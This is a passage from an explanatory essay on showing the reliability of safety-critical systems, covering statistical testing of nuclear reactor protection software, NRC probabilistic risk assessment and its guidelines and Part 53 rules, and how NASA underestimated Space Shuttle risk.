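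Independence between runs is easier to achieve for a protection system than for most software. Operators normally reset the system after a trip, so each run can start from the same state, and testers can run years of demands in quick succession. This approach fails if the software's response depends on how long it has been running. For example, a counter that overflows after three months would never overflow in a test that restarts the program every few minutes. Repeating scenarios also undermines independence, because software usually responds to identical inputs in the same way. If 5,000 runs consist of 500 scenarios repeated ten times, they support a bound of about 0.9% instead of 0.09%.

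The tests also need an oracle, the person or program that decides whether each response was correct. For a reactor the correct response is usually simple, since every simulated emergency should cause a trip. If the oracle detects only a random half of all failures, the bound doubles. If it never detects one kind of failure, such as a trip that comes too late, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

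The minimum of 100 tests matters least. It probably keeps a common approximation accurate, in which the bound at confidence 1 − a is ln(1/a) divided by the number of tests. With ten tests at 99% confidence, the approximation gives 46% instead of the exact 37%. The error is conservative, and nobody would license a reactor on so few tests.

If a test fails, engineers can still calculate a bound on the probability of failure. One failure in 5,000 tests would give 96% confidence that this probability is below 10⁻³. But the engineers would correct the fault, which creates a different program, and the earlier tests would not count in full as evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad correction can make the software worse by any amount. The usual practice is to restart the count of failure-free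 tests from zero after a correction.

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, tested a device that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units within seven seconds. In over 3,000 tests, the device missed some changes just beyond the limit. It rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which the manufacturer had not documented. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests, with no failures.

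Restarting the tests after a failure gives an inadequate program another chance to pass. If it has a 1% chance of passing each campaign, and the corrections don't help, it has about a 5% chance of passing at least one of five fresh campaigns. An assessor therefore needs to know how many campaigns came before the one without failures.

### Two further demands and a limit

Approval was always meant to require more than clean tests. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted comprehensive testing, evidence about how the software had been produced, and an independent assessment of the design.

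ONR now calls its two demands "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building measures". For the first, the developer must show good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning, including recognised software standards, quality management and tests of every function. For the second, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. The team's work includes static analysis, which looks for faults in the code without running it. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but it wants the case for the software to rest mainly on this non-statistical evidence.

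Static analysis and testing are worth combining. Static analysis might reveal a fault that would show up once in ten million demands, which 5,000 tests would almost certainly miss. But it doesn't produce a failure probability, and it can't reveal that the specification was wrong for the plant. If the independent team finds many faults, the developer has to correct them and also re-examine the production process to satisfy ONR, since a process that let through many known faults has probably let through others.

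Even with all this evidence, ONR regards 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) gave the same limit, and Littlewood and Strigini trace it to draft guidance from 1991. The current guide, issue 7 (December 2023), has no technical changes from issue 6, and its next major review is due in December 2026. It now gives the number of tests needed for 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence as about 46,000 instead of 50,000 because it rounds the result of the same formula more closely.

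ONR bases the limit on a judgment about the complexity of computer systems and the current state of software engineering, not on that formula, and both versions allow for a lower figure if techniques improve. The limit applies to claims at high confidence, meaning 95% to 99%. For calculations of a plant's overall accident risk, ONR may accept a best estimate at 50% confidence, which requires about 7,000 tests without failure for 10⁻⁴. A figure of 10⁻⁴ means little without its confidence level, because the same 7,000 tests support only 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

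### From 5,000 tests to 50,000

The next British design to raise the question was the UK EPR, which EDF and Areva submitted for approval and EDF is building at Hinkley Point C. *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, by the regulator ONR, records that the companies proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and might investigate a further 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR still expected 50,000 tests. For a claim of 10⁻⁴, 5,000 tests without failure give only 39% confidence.

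By 2017, EDF was planning to run 50,000 tests on the final software at 99% confidence, according to *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's account of its research on such tests. These tests cannot begin until the software is final. ONR (2024) found that ordinary functional testing of the protection system was under way in March 2024 at a test facility in Erlangen, Germany.

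A simulator makes it easy to run many tests, but the results may not hold for the real equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that once faster computers remove the limit on the number of tests, the trustworthiness of the test harness and the oracle becomes the main concern. An assessor who sees a 0.1% chance that the simulator misrepresents the real equipment can't bring the worst-case expected failure probability below 0.001, however many simulated tests succeed. Therefore, 5,000 tests on real equipment may be stronger evidence than one would judge from their number alone.

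The requirement for the whole plant had also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the UK EPR's protection needed a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ at Sizewell B. At one minute per test, showing 10⁻⁷ directly at 99% confidence would take about 88 years of continuous testing, and showing 10⁻⁹ would take nearly 9,000 years. Failure probabilities this low can only come from combining several systems, and ONR asked the companies to justify the reliability they claimed for each protection system and for the systems combined.

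### A bound from tests of the parts

Testers often can't get a complete protection system. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, they could get the hardware for only one component, according to Bishop and Povyakalo, who therefore worked out what failure-free tests of separate components imply for the whole system.

Their method starts by listing the smallest combinations of components whose joint failure would defeat the system. For each combination, it adds up the tests on its members. If Nmin is the lowest of these totals, the failure bound for the system's software is

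ln(1/a) / Nmin

If a system has three channels with different software and trips the reactor when at least two of them signal a trip, any two failed channels can prevent a trip. In the worst case, exactly two channels share a fault that makes both fail on the same fraction q of demands. Each test of either channel then exposes the fault with probability q, so if the two channels receive n tests in total, all of them pass with probability (1 − q)^n. Tests on the third channel can't expose the fault, because that channel doesn't have it. The worst pair is therefore the one with the fewest tests in total.

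At 95% confidence, 3,000 tests in total give these bounds:

| Tests on the three channels | Different software | Identical software |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 100, 100 and 2,800 | 1.5% | 0.10% |

When the channels run identical software, a test on any channel tests the same program, so all 3,000 tests count however they are divided between channels. This is useful if only one channel is available. The calculation covers only software faults, so the engineers have to analyse hardware breakdowns separately.

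The bound needs independent test runs, but it doesn't assume that the channels fail independently. Clean tests of each channel separately don't show whether the channels' faults overlap, and in experiments, independently written programs failed together more often than independence predicts. Assuming independence would make the bound much lower. A thousand clean tests limit each channel's failure probability to about 0.3%, and if the channels failed independently at that rate, two or more would fail together on only about 0.003% of demands.

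The table's figures are worse for a system with different software versions because the tests can prove less about it. Diversity may well reduce the true failure probability, but to get credit for that, the developer would need evidence about how many faults the versions share. Bishop and Povyakalo think this would be difficult to justify without further research.

### Why testing can't show aviation's 10⁻⁹

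Aviation has a much stricter requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing many units at once would take less time than the hundreds of thousands of years that a single unit would need, but still too long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and calculates that 10,000 units on test would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Testers can rarely afford more than ten units of such equipment.

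Reactor protection software is easier to test than flight-control software because it acts so rarely. Flight-control software processes ten or more inputs a second and could fail on any of them. In Butler and Finelli's analysis, the required testing time is proportional to the number of inputs per mission. At a tenth of a second per test, it falls from over a million years for ten inputs a second to 16 days for one input a month. If a reactor needs to trip about once a year, 5,000 demands represent 5,000 years of operation, and a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand corresponds to roughly one failure in nine million hours. That failure rate is still about a hundred times higher than aviation allows, but at Sizewell B the hardware backup provides the remaining reliability for the more likely faults.

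Other kinds of evidence also fall short. Developers can find and remove faults during testing, but the remaining faults are the ones that appear least often, so they take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging trends of six programs to the reliability that aircraft need, and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

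It is hard to prove that voting between separately written programs works, even though the approach looks more promising. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together less than once in a billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. Testers who took a century without joint failures as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

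Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. After such a short test, an observer can believe in a typical life of a million hours only if they already believed in it before the test. A good record for the development method provides little support. If ten earlier products of the same method all met their requirement, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one about an 8% chance of missing it.

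They allow that extremely reliable software could exist, but argue that nobody could know a product was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. In 2011 they still held this view, but they rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability a developer can show depends on the system and the evidence available. A protection program of a few lines can support a stronger claim than an air traffic control network.

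### Relying on standards or asking less of the software

The aviation industry has relied on development standards. DO-178B, its guidance on certifying software, sets no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters didn't trust the available ways of estimating them. It guides developers towards good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarise this approach as demanding a very low failure probability, then accepting that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

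Defenders of the standard have used the same arguments about testing to say that a regulator shouldn't ask for a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ if nobody can provide one. Some engineers also fear that a demand for numbers would waste effort and encourage developers to deceive themselves. These are reasonable objections to a made-up number, but they don't show that following the standard achieves 10⁻⁹. As of 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve reliability. They suggest treating good practice as evidence that software may be entirely free of faults, rather than as evidence that it fails at a particular low rate.

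The alternative is to admit limited confidence and require only what the developer can demonstrate. For a plant under design, this means arranging the other safeguards so that less depends on the software, as at Sizewell B. For a system already designed, the regulator could accept a weaker requirement, at least for the first years of operation, or refuse approval. Littlewood and Strigini want this decision made openly as a judgment about acceptable risk, without stretching the technical evidence to justify it.

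Sizewell B used both approaches, with standards for the production of the software and a modest numerical claim for the result. The claim could be modest because simple hardware can put a reactor into a safe state. An aircraft can't switch off in flight, and its computers may provide functions that no simple backup could, such as protection against pilot error. For such a system, Littlewood and Strigini would have the regulator weigh those benefits against the reliability that the developer can demonstrate. They are more sceptical about replacing a component of an already safe system with complex software that only does the same job, because the software must then match the existing safety record, and no feasible test can show that it will.

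## US reactor licensing: deciding from a probabilistic risk assessment

Nobody can test a whole reactor until its core melts, so regulators have to calculate how often a core would melt by analyzing the failures of the reactor's parts. A probabilistic risk assessment lists the scenarios that lead to harm and adds up their frequencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used such assessments to judge changes to existing plants. Since April 2026, applicants for new plants have also been able to use licensing rules built around this kind of analysis.

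### From a lost power line to a core-damage frequency

An assessment starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of the power lines that connect the plant to the grid. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep cooling it, and most of those pumps need electricity. An event tree traces what could happen next, splitting at each safeguard into one branch where it works and another where it fails. A fault tree works backwards from one of these failures to the combinations of broken parts, maintenance and mistakes that would cause it.

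Consider an invented plant that loses the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and either of them can run the pumps. Each diesel fails on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it. Each is also out for maintenance 1% of the time, though never both at once. Finally, there is a 0.1% chance of a common-cause failure that stops both, such as contaminated fuel. The fault tree for losing all emergency power then has three entries:

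- Both diesels fail separately: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004
- One is out for maintenance and the other fails: 2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0004
- A common cause stops both: 0.001

The sum is 0.0018. By the union bound this is an upper limit, but events this rare rarely occur together, so it is close to the exact value.

With neither the grid nor the diesels, the plant still has one pump that runs on steam and needs only batteries for its controls. If this pump fails, the operators have about an hour to restore power. If it works, they have until the batteries run out. With a 5% chance that the pump fails, a 50% chance of missing the one-hour deadline and a 10% chance of missing the later one, the event tree has four endings:

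| Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Share of blackouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | 85.5% | Core safe |
| Works | No | 9.5% | Core damage |
| Fails | Yes | 2.5% | Core safe |
| Fails | No | 2.5% | Core damage |

So 12% of blackouts damage the core, and the core-damage frequency from this initiating event is

0.03 × 0.0018 × 0.12 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

or about once in 150,000 years. The analysts do the same for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other initiating events, and add the results. Say the total for this plant is 4 × 10⁻⁵.

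More than half of the blackout figure comes from the common-cause entry. Analysts who treated the diesels as independent would leave it out and get 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. Double failures are too rare to have produced much data, so the most important number in this fault tree is also one of the least certain.

### Sound method, overconfident numbers

The first full probabilistic risk assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed two plants and extended the results to 100 reactors. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. A summary for general readers compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

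After heavy criticism of the study, NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated frequency of meltdowns was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. It blamed thin data, poor statistical methods and the difficulty of accounting for common-cause failures. It still considered event trees and fault trees sound and thought NRC should use them more. The group found the study's summary a poor description of the study and open to misuse. In January 1979 NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

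Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on a break in the largest pipe. The study was therefore a better guide to where plants were weak than to how often they would melt down.

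### From deaths to damaged cores

A calculated frequency is of little use for a decision without an acceptance threshold. NRC set thresholds in its safety goals of August 1986, under which reactors should not add significantly to the other risks people face. Reactor accidents should add at most 0.1% to the risk of dying soon after an accident of any kind for a person living within about a mile of a plant, and at most 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 of cancer, so the limits come to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. NRC calls these limits the quantitative health objectives.

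To compare a plant with these objectives directly, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation, the doses people receive and the resulting deaths. Few assessments go that far. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses two simpler quantities: core-damage frequency in place of the cancer risk, with a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and large early release frequency in place of the risk of early death, with a benchmark of 10⁻⁵. The latter counts accidents in which radioactive material escapes before the authorities can evacuate or shelter the people nearby.

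The benchmarks can stand in for the health objectives if accidents are not too deadly. A plant at the core damage benchmark meets the cancer objective if core damage gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. A plant at the large early release benchmark meets the early-death objective if such a release gives a close neighbour no more than a 5% chance of early death. Whether these conditions hold depends on the reactor's type and site, and the benchmarks come from experience with large water-cooled plants.

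Both benchmarks apply to a single plant. If each of 100 reactors had a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the country could expect one core-damage accident per century. NRC became stricter with new designs in 1990, when it added a goal of 10⁻⁶ per year for all large releases, early or late. It also wanted the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, to fail in fewer than one in ten core-damage accidents.

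### How much extra risk NRC will consider

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is for owners of water-cooled plants who want to change something their licence fixes, such as how often they test a valve. The change must comply with the regulations unless the owner is asking for an exemption. It must also be consistent with defence in depth (several successive protections against an accident) and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the results.

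For the size of the increase, NRC gives these guidelines, all per reactor-year:

| Increase in core-damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring a calculated total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage, or 10⁻⁵ for large early releases |
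| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

NRC will consider a request only if it meets both sets of guidelines, and meeting them does not guarantee approval. The first row has an exception. If operating history or other evidence suggests that a plant's total is considerably above 10⁻⁴, NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it.

The NRC acknowledges that, in theory, it could let owners drop any measure that isn't required for adequate protection of the public, if the measure did little for safety or cost too much for what it achieved. It chose a stricter policy because the risk assessments are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

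Small increases can add up. A plant that starts at 4 × 10⁻⁵ would exceed 10⁻⁴ after 67 changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ each, even though each change falls in the first row. NRC therefore wants owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes. It also lets them combine related changes so that improvements offset increases. However, they may not use a reduction in risk from an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, to offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely one, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. This restriction is sensible because risk estimates are usually less reliable for rare events.

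### One request worked through

Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants more time for diesel repairs. The licence requires a shutdown if a diesel is out for more than three days, and the owner asks for fourteen. The owner expects that each diesel would then be out 3% of the time instead of 1%. In the fault tree, the maintenance entry rises from 0.0004 to 0.0012, and the increase in core-damage frequency is

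0.03 × 0.0008 × 0.12 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

If 5% of these accidents lead to a large early release, the frequency of such releases rises by 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Both increases fall in the middle row of the table, so the decision also depends on the plant's total frequencies. The plant's core-damage frequency would be about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ after the change, which is below 10⁻⁴. If its large early release frequency is below 10⁻⁵, NRC can consider the request.

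The same request would fail if the plant's total were 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The owner could then offer to limit each diesel's outages to 1.5% of the time, which would lower the increase to 7 × 10⁻⁷. NRC asks owners whose results are close to a limit whether they could achieve the change with less added risk. Having each diesel out for 10% of the time would add 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than NRC would normally consider at any plant.

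These yearly averages include short periods of much higher risk. While one diesel is out, the other is the only source of emergency power, and the frequency of core damage from blackouts is more than 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the steam-driven pump is also out, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Owners who get longer repair times must therefore have a programme for checking the plant's state before they take equipment out of service.

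Monitoring is feasible because parts fail far more often than cores melt. An owner can't verify a claim of one accident in 150,000 years by watching a single plant, but can check the 2% failure probability of the diesels. If the owner tests each diesel monthly, there should be one or two failures in three years. If there are four or five, the assessment is probably too optimistic. The NRC wants monitoring to reveal this kind of decline in reliability long before it endangers the public, and it expects owners to phase in a change if the evidence for it is uncertain.

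### Why the boundaries are blurry

NRC describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry". The figures are approximate, and reviewers examine a request more closely the nearer it is to a line. If a request is slightly over a line, the owner can argue that the analysis was too pessimistic, or that the change has benefits the assessment doesn't count. This leeway exists only if NRC makes the decision. Where owners may approve certain changes themselves, they have to treat the guidelines as firm limits. This is reasonable because an owner has an interest in resolving doubts in favour of the change.

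The guidelines are also not sharp cutoffs because the risk estimates are uncertain. The guide distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, including parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the event and fault trees, such as the probability that a diesel generator fails. Analysts give each of these numbers a probability distribution and calculate the distribution of the result. NRC compares the mean of that distribution with the guidelines. The mean suits a decision based on expected harm, but the true value could be much higher. Suppose analysts believe that a plant's core-damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year with 90% probability and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year with 10% probability. The mean is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant meets the guideline of 10⁻⁴ despite a 10% chance that its true frequency is five times the guideline.

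Even the mean is easy to get wrong if one uncertain number appears twice. Two diesels of the same type probably have the same failure probability. If that probability is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the mean chance that both fail is 0.05%, the average of 1% squared (0.01%) and 3% squared (0.09%). Squaring the average probability of 2% gives 0.04%, which is too low.

Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent something, such as operators' behaviour or common-cause failures. NRC asks owners to try reasonable alternatives and to show that the request generally stays in the same row. If the chance of a common-cause failure at the invented plant were three times as high, the frequency of core damage from blackouts would double to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The increase from longer repairs would still be 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, because a cause that stops both diesels does so whether or not one of them is under repair.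 An advantage of judging changes is that errors in parts of the assessment that the change doesn't touch mostly cancel out of the difference, even though they affect the total.

Other errors don't cancel. If the operators were twice as likely to miss the later deadline for restoring power, the increase would be 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the plant also lost grid power twice as often, the increase would be just over 10⁻⁵, which would move the request from the middle row to the last.

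The third kind, completeness uncertainty, comes from what the analysts left out. Some assessments omit certain external hazards or the periods when the reactor is shut down, even though methods for including them exist. NRC knows of no method for including other influences, such as how well the plant's organisation works. It considers the size of the missing contribution difficult or impossible to determine.

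A hazard left out of the model can add more risk than everything in it, and better data on diesel failures would not reveal the omission. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all of its emergency generators. If a flood did the same to the invented plant once in 10,000 years, it would add at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the core-damage frequency, almost twice the total calculated above for blackouts.

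An owner with an incomplete assessment can extend it, accept stricter guidelines or argue that the missing parts don't matter for this request. The NRC also suggests designing the change so that it doesn't affect anything the assessment leaves out. For example, if the assessment doesn't cover shutdown periods, the owner can propose a change that has no effect during shutdown.

### What NRC judges apart from the number

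NRC judges defence in depth separately mainly because it also protects against failures nobody has thought of, which no assessment can include. The guide describes four layers: a robust plant where dangerous events are rare, systems that prevent core damage if one occurs, a containment that holds radioactive material if the core is damaged, and emergency plans for the people outside. A change should not make any layer much less effective. The owner can use calculated results to help show this but can't rely on them alone.

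A purely numerical rule could allow a plant to lose a whole layer of protection. If a plant's core-damage frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷, its large early release frequency can be no higher, even without a containment. Removing the containment would therefore satisfy the release guidelines and hardly affect the core-damage frequency. But the public's safety would then depend entirely on the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, including its assumptions about common-cause failures and the completeness of its list of accidents.

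Under the guide, a change also should not create new ways for one cause to defeat several safeguards, rely too heavily on procedures in place of equipment, or make dangerous human errors much more likely. For the diesel request, the owner would have to justify going without a backup for up to two weeks at a time. The guide permits such conditions if they are rare or short enough. An owner who promised to bring in a portable generator during repairs would have a better case than one who promised only extra inspections.

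A safety margin is the difference between what a part can withstand and what an accident would demand of it. Event trees and fault trees largely leave out this margin, because a pump that delivers barely enough water is classed as a success, just like one that delivers twice as much. A change to the plant could therefore use up most of a margin without altering the calculated accident frequency. For this reason, the NRC checks whether the plant still meets the approved engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in the plant's safety analysis. If the owner proposes new criteria, these must still leave enough margin for errors in the analysis and data.

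The separate checks may block a safe change, and the NRC has no formula for how much defence in depth is enough. But if the risk estimate could override these checks, they would not protect against errors in the estimate.

### Part 53: a risk test without a number

In March 2026 the NRC published *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a set of licensing rules known as Part 53. The rules cover new plants of any design, including those not cooled by water, and took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is optional and the older licensing routes remain open, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

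Part 53 sets a fixed radiation limit for one group of accidents, called design-basis accidents. Applicants must select these postulated accidents, which the plant's safety equipment has to control. CustomsMobile's *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, a reprint of section 53.210, says that a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period after the release begins. eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, the government's online text of section 53.450, requires deterministic methods for analyzing these accidents. The applicant may rely only on safety-related equipment and approved human actions, and must show conservatively that the plant stays within the limit.

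For all other accidents that the application covers, the test is based on risk. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (section 53.220) requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives". The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but the section sets no numerical values for them. Applicants propose both the metrics and the objectives, and can support them with a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination of the two. They must update the analysis at least every five years while the plant operates.

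An earlier draft of the rule would have made the 1986 health objectives numerical limits on a plant's cumulative risk. In comments published by NRC, one commissioner explained deleting that paragraph by saying that the safety goals apply to reactors in general and were never meant for individual plants. The final rule leaves the objectives out, but NRC still accepts them as one way to comply.

In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours nuclear power, calls the rule a viable route for new reactors but considers its failure to define "safe enough" a serious weakness. Applicants may propose their own metrics, but most will choose established benchmarks to avoid trouble with the regulator. The health objectives would then become the standard in practice, but without the clarity that writing them into law would provide.

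People who commented on the draft rule criticized the same provision for several reasons. One asked NRC for actual numbers. Another wanted the health objectives in the rule to put human health ahead of efficiency, and a third feared that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. One commenter called it unrealistic to expect an applicant to develop a new metric within a single application when NRC had taken years to develop its own. Others proposed moving the risk metrics out of the rule and into guidance.

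In its replies, NRC (2026) says that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. Assurance comes from all the requirements together, including the dose limit for design-basis accidents and a rule against relying solely on any one engineered feature, human action or procedure. NRC also wants to allow for different technologies. For example, core damage may have no clear meaning in a molten salt reactor, where the fuel can be liquid in normal operation. The developer of a very small reactor might prefer to show that even its worst credible accident would expose the public to little radiation, rather than calculate how often accidents occur. NRC acknowledges the concern that this flexibility may make its decisions less predictable, but denies that the health objectives will become compulsory in practice.

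These reasons justify leaving out a core-damage limit better than they justify leaving out every number. A neighbour's risk of death means the same thing whatever the reactor's design. A published number also doesn't have to settle the decision alone, since Regulatory Guide 1.174 combines numbers with discretion and separate checks. The guide also applies benchmarks derived from the safety goals to individual plants, which weakens the commissioner's objection. But the guide is advice that NRC can depart from, whereas a number in the rule would be a legal limit. A plant calculated to be 10% over that limit would be in breach even if the calculation were uncertain by a factor of ten.

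Guidance can provide a benchmark without this drawback, and the NRC has started to write some. In August 2026 it published a draft of *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes acceptable ways to develop the metrics and objectives, and invited comments until 21 September. Applicants will have less reason to default to the health objectives if the final version contains many usable alternatives.

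## Crewed spaceflight: telling decision-makers the risk

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100, while managers had put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

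### Where the two figures came from

Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had reached a figure close to the engineers' by counting failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that careful inspection could bring it to a little under 1 in 100. A Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the chance of a booster failure.

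Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of the failures in the second half. If one more serious failure occurred in the next 250,000 seconds, and each flight took 500 seconds, the chance of failure would be 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Engineers also disagreed widely, with those at NASA's Marshall center estimating 1 in 300 and the manufacturer's estimating 1 in 10,000. Managers again said 1 in 100,000.

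*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, by Harry Jones, traces the managers' figure back to the Moon programme. A NASA analysis had given Apollo less than a 5% chance of success. The agency's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. NASA returned to risk analysis for the Shuttle only because it planned to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. The first study found that boosters like the Shuttle's had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force called this "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". An internal analysis at NASA's Johnson center then put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

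Managers therefore used the same figure for the risk of a booster failure, an engine failure and the loss of the whole vehicle. Adding up the risks of the separate scenarios could not have produced that result, because the total would have been larger than any one of them.

### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record rules out the managers' figure but doesn't confirm the engineers', because the 95% confidence interval for the average risk runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

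The average also hides large changes in risk over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Teri Hamlin, 2011) recalculates the risk of earlier flights using NASA's final risk model of the Shuttle, which included the lessons of both accidents. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. If that is right, the engineers had also underestimated the risk, by a factor of about eight.

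This estimate comes from a model, but the flight record doesn't contradict it. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. By the zero-failure formula, the 24 safe flights before it rule out only risks above 12% per flight, or about 1 in 9, at 95% confidence. A vehicle with a 1 in 10 risk per flight would complete 24 flights safely about 8% of the time.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that, just before Challenger's last flight in 1986, the true risk was about five times what a competent, detailed assessment would have calculated from the known dangers. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given 1 in 50. They propose adding a margin for risks that analysts don't know about or underrate. With a ratio of five, a vehicle that must meet a threshold of 1 in 100 would need a calculated risk of 1 in 500. The right ratio for a new system is a guess from history, though the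 ratio for nuclear reactors is similar. Reactor cores have melted about four times as often as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights. It fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger, rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, and fell by about 35% after Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the risk of launch vehicles, including the Shuttle, in which the risk halves every 40 flights or so. Hamlin's abrupt changes seem the better guide for a single vehicle, because its risk drops only when engineers discover a danger and remove it, not with each safe flight.

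### Damage as proof of safety

NASA had warnings before Challenger. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, on several flights, once to a depth of a third of a ring's radius. A test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the data behind it were twice or half the predicted value.

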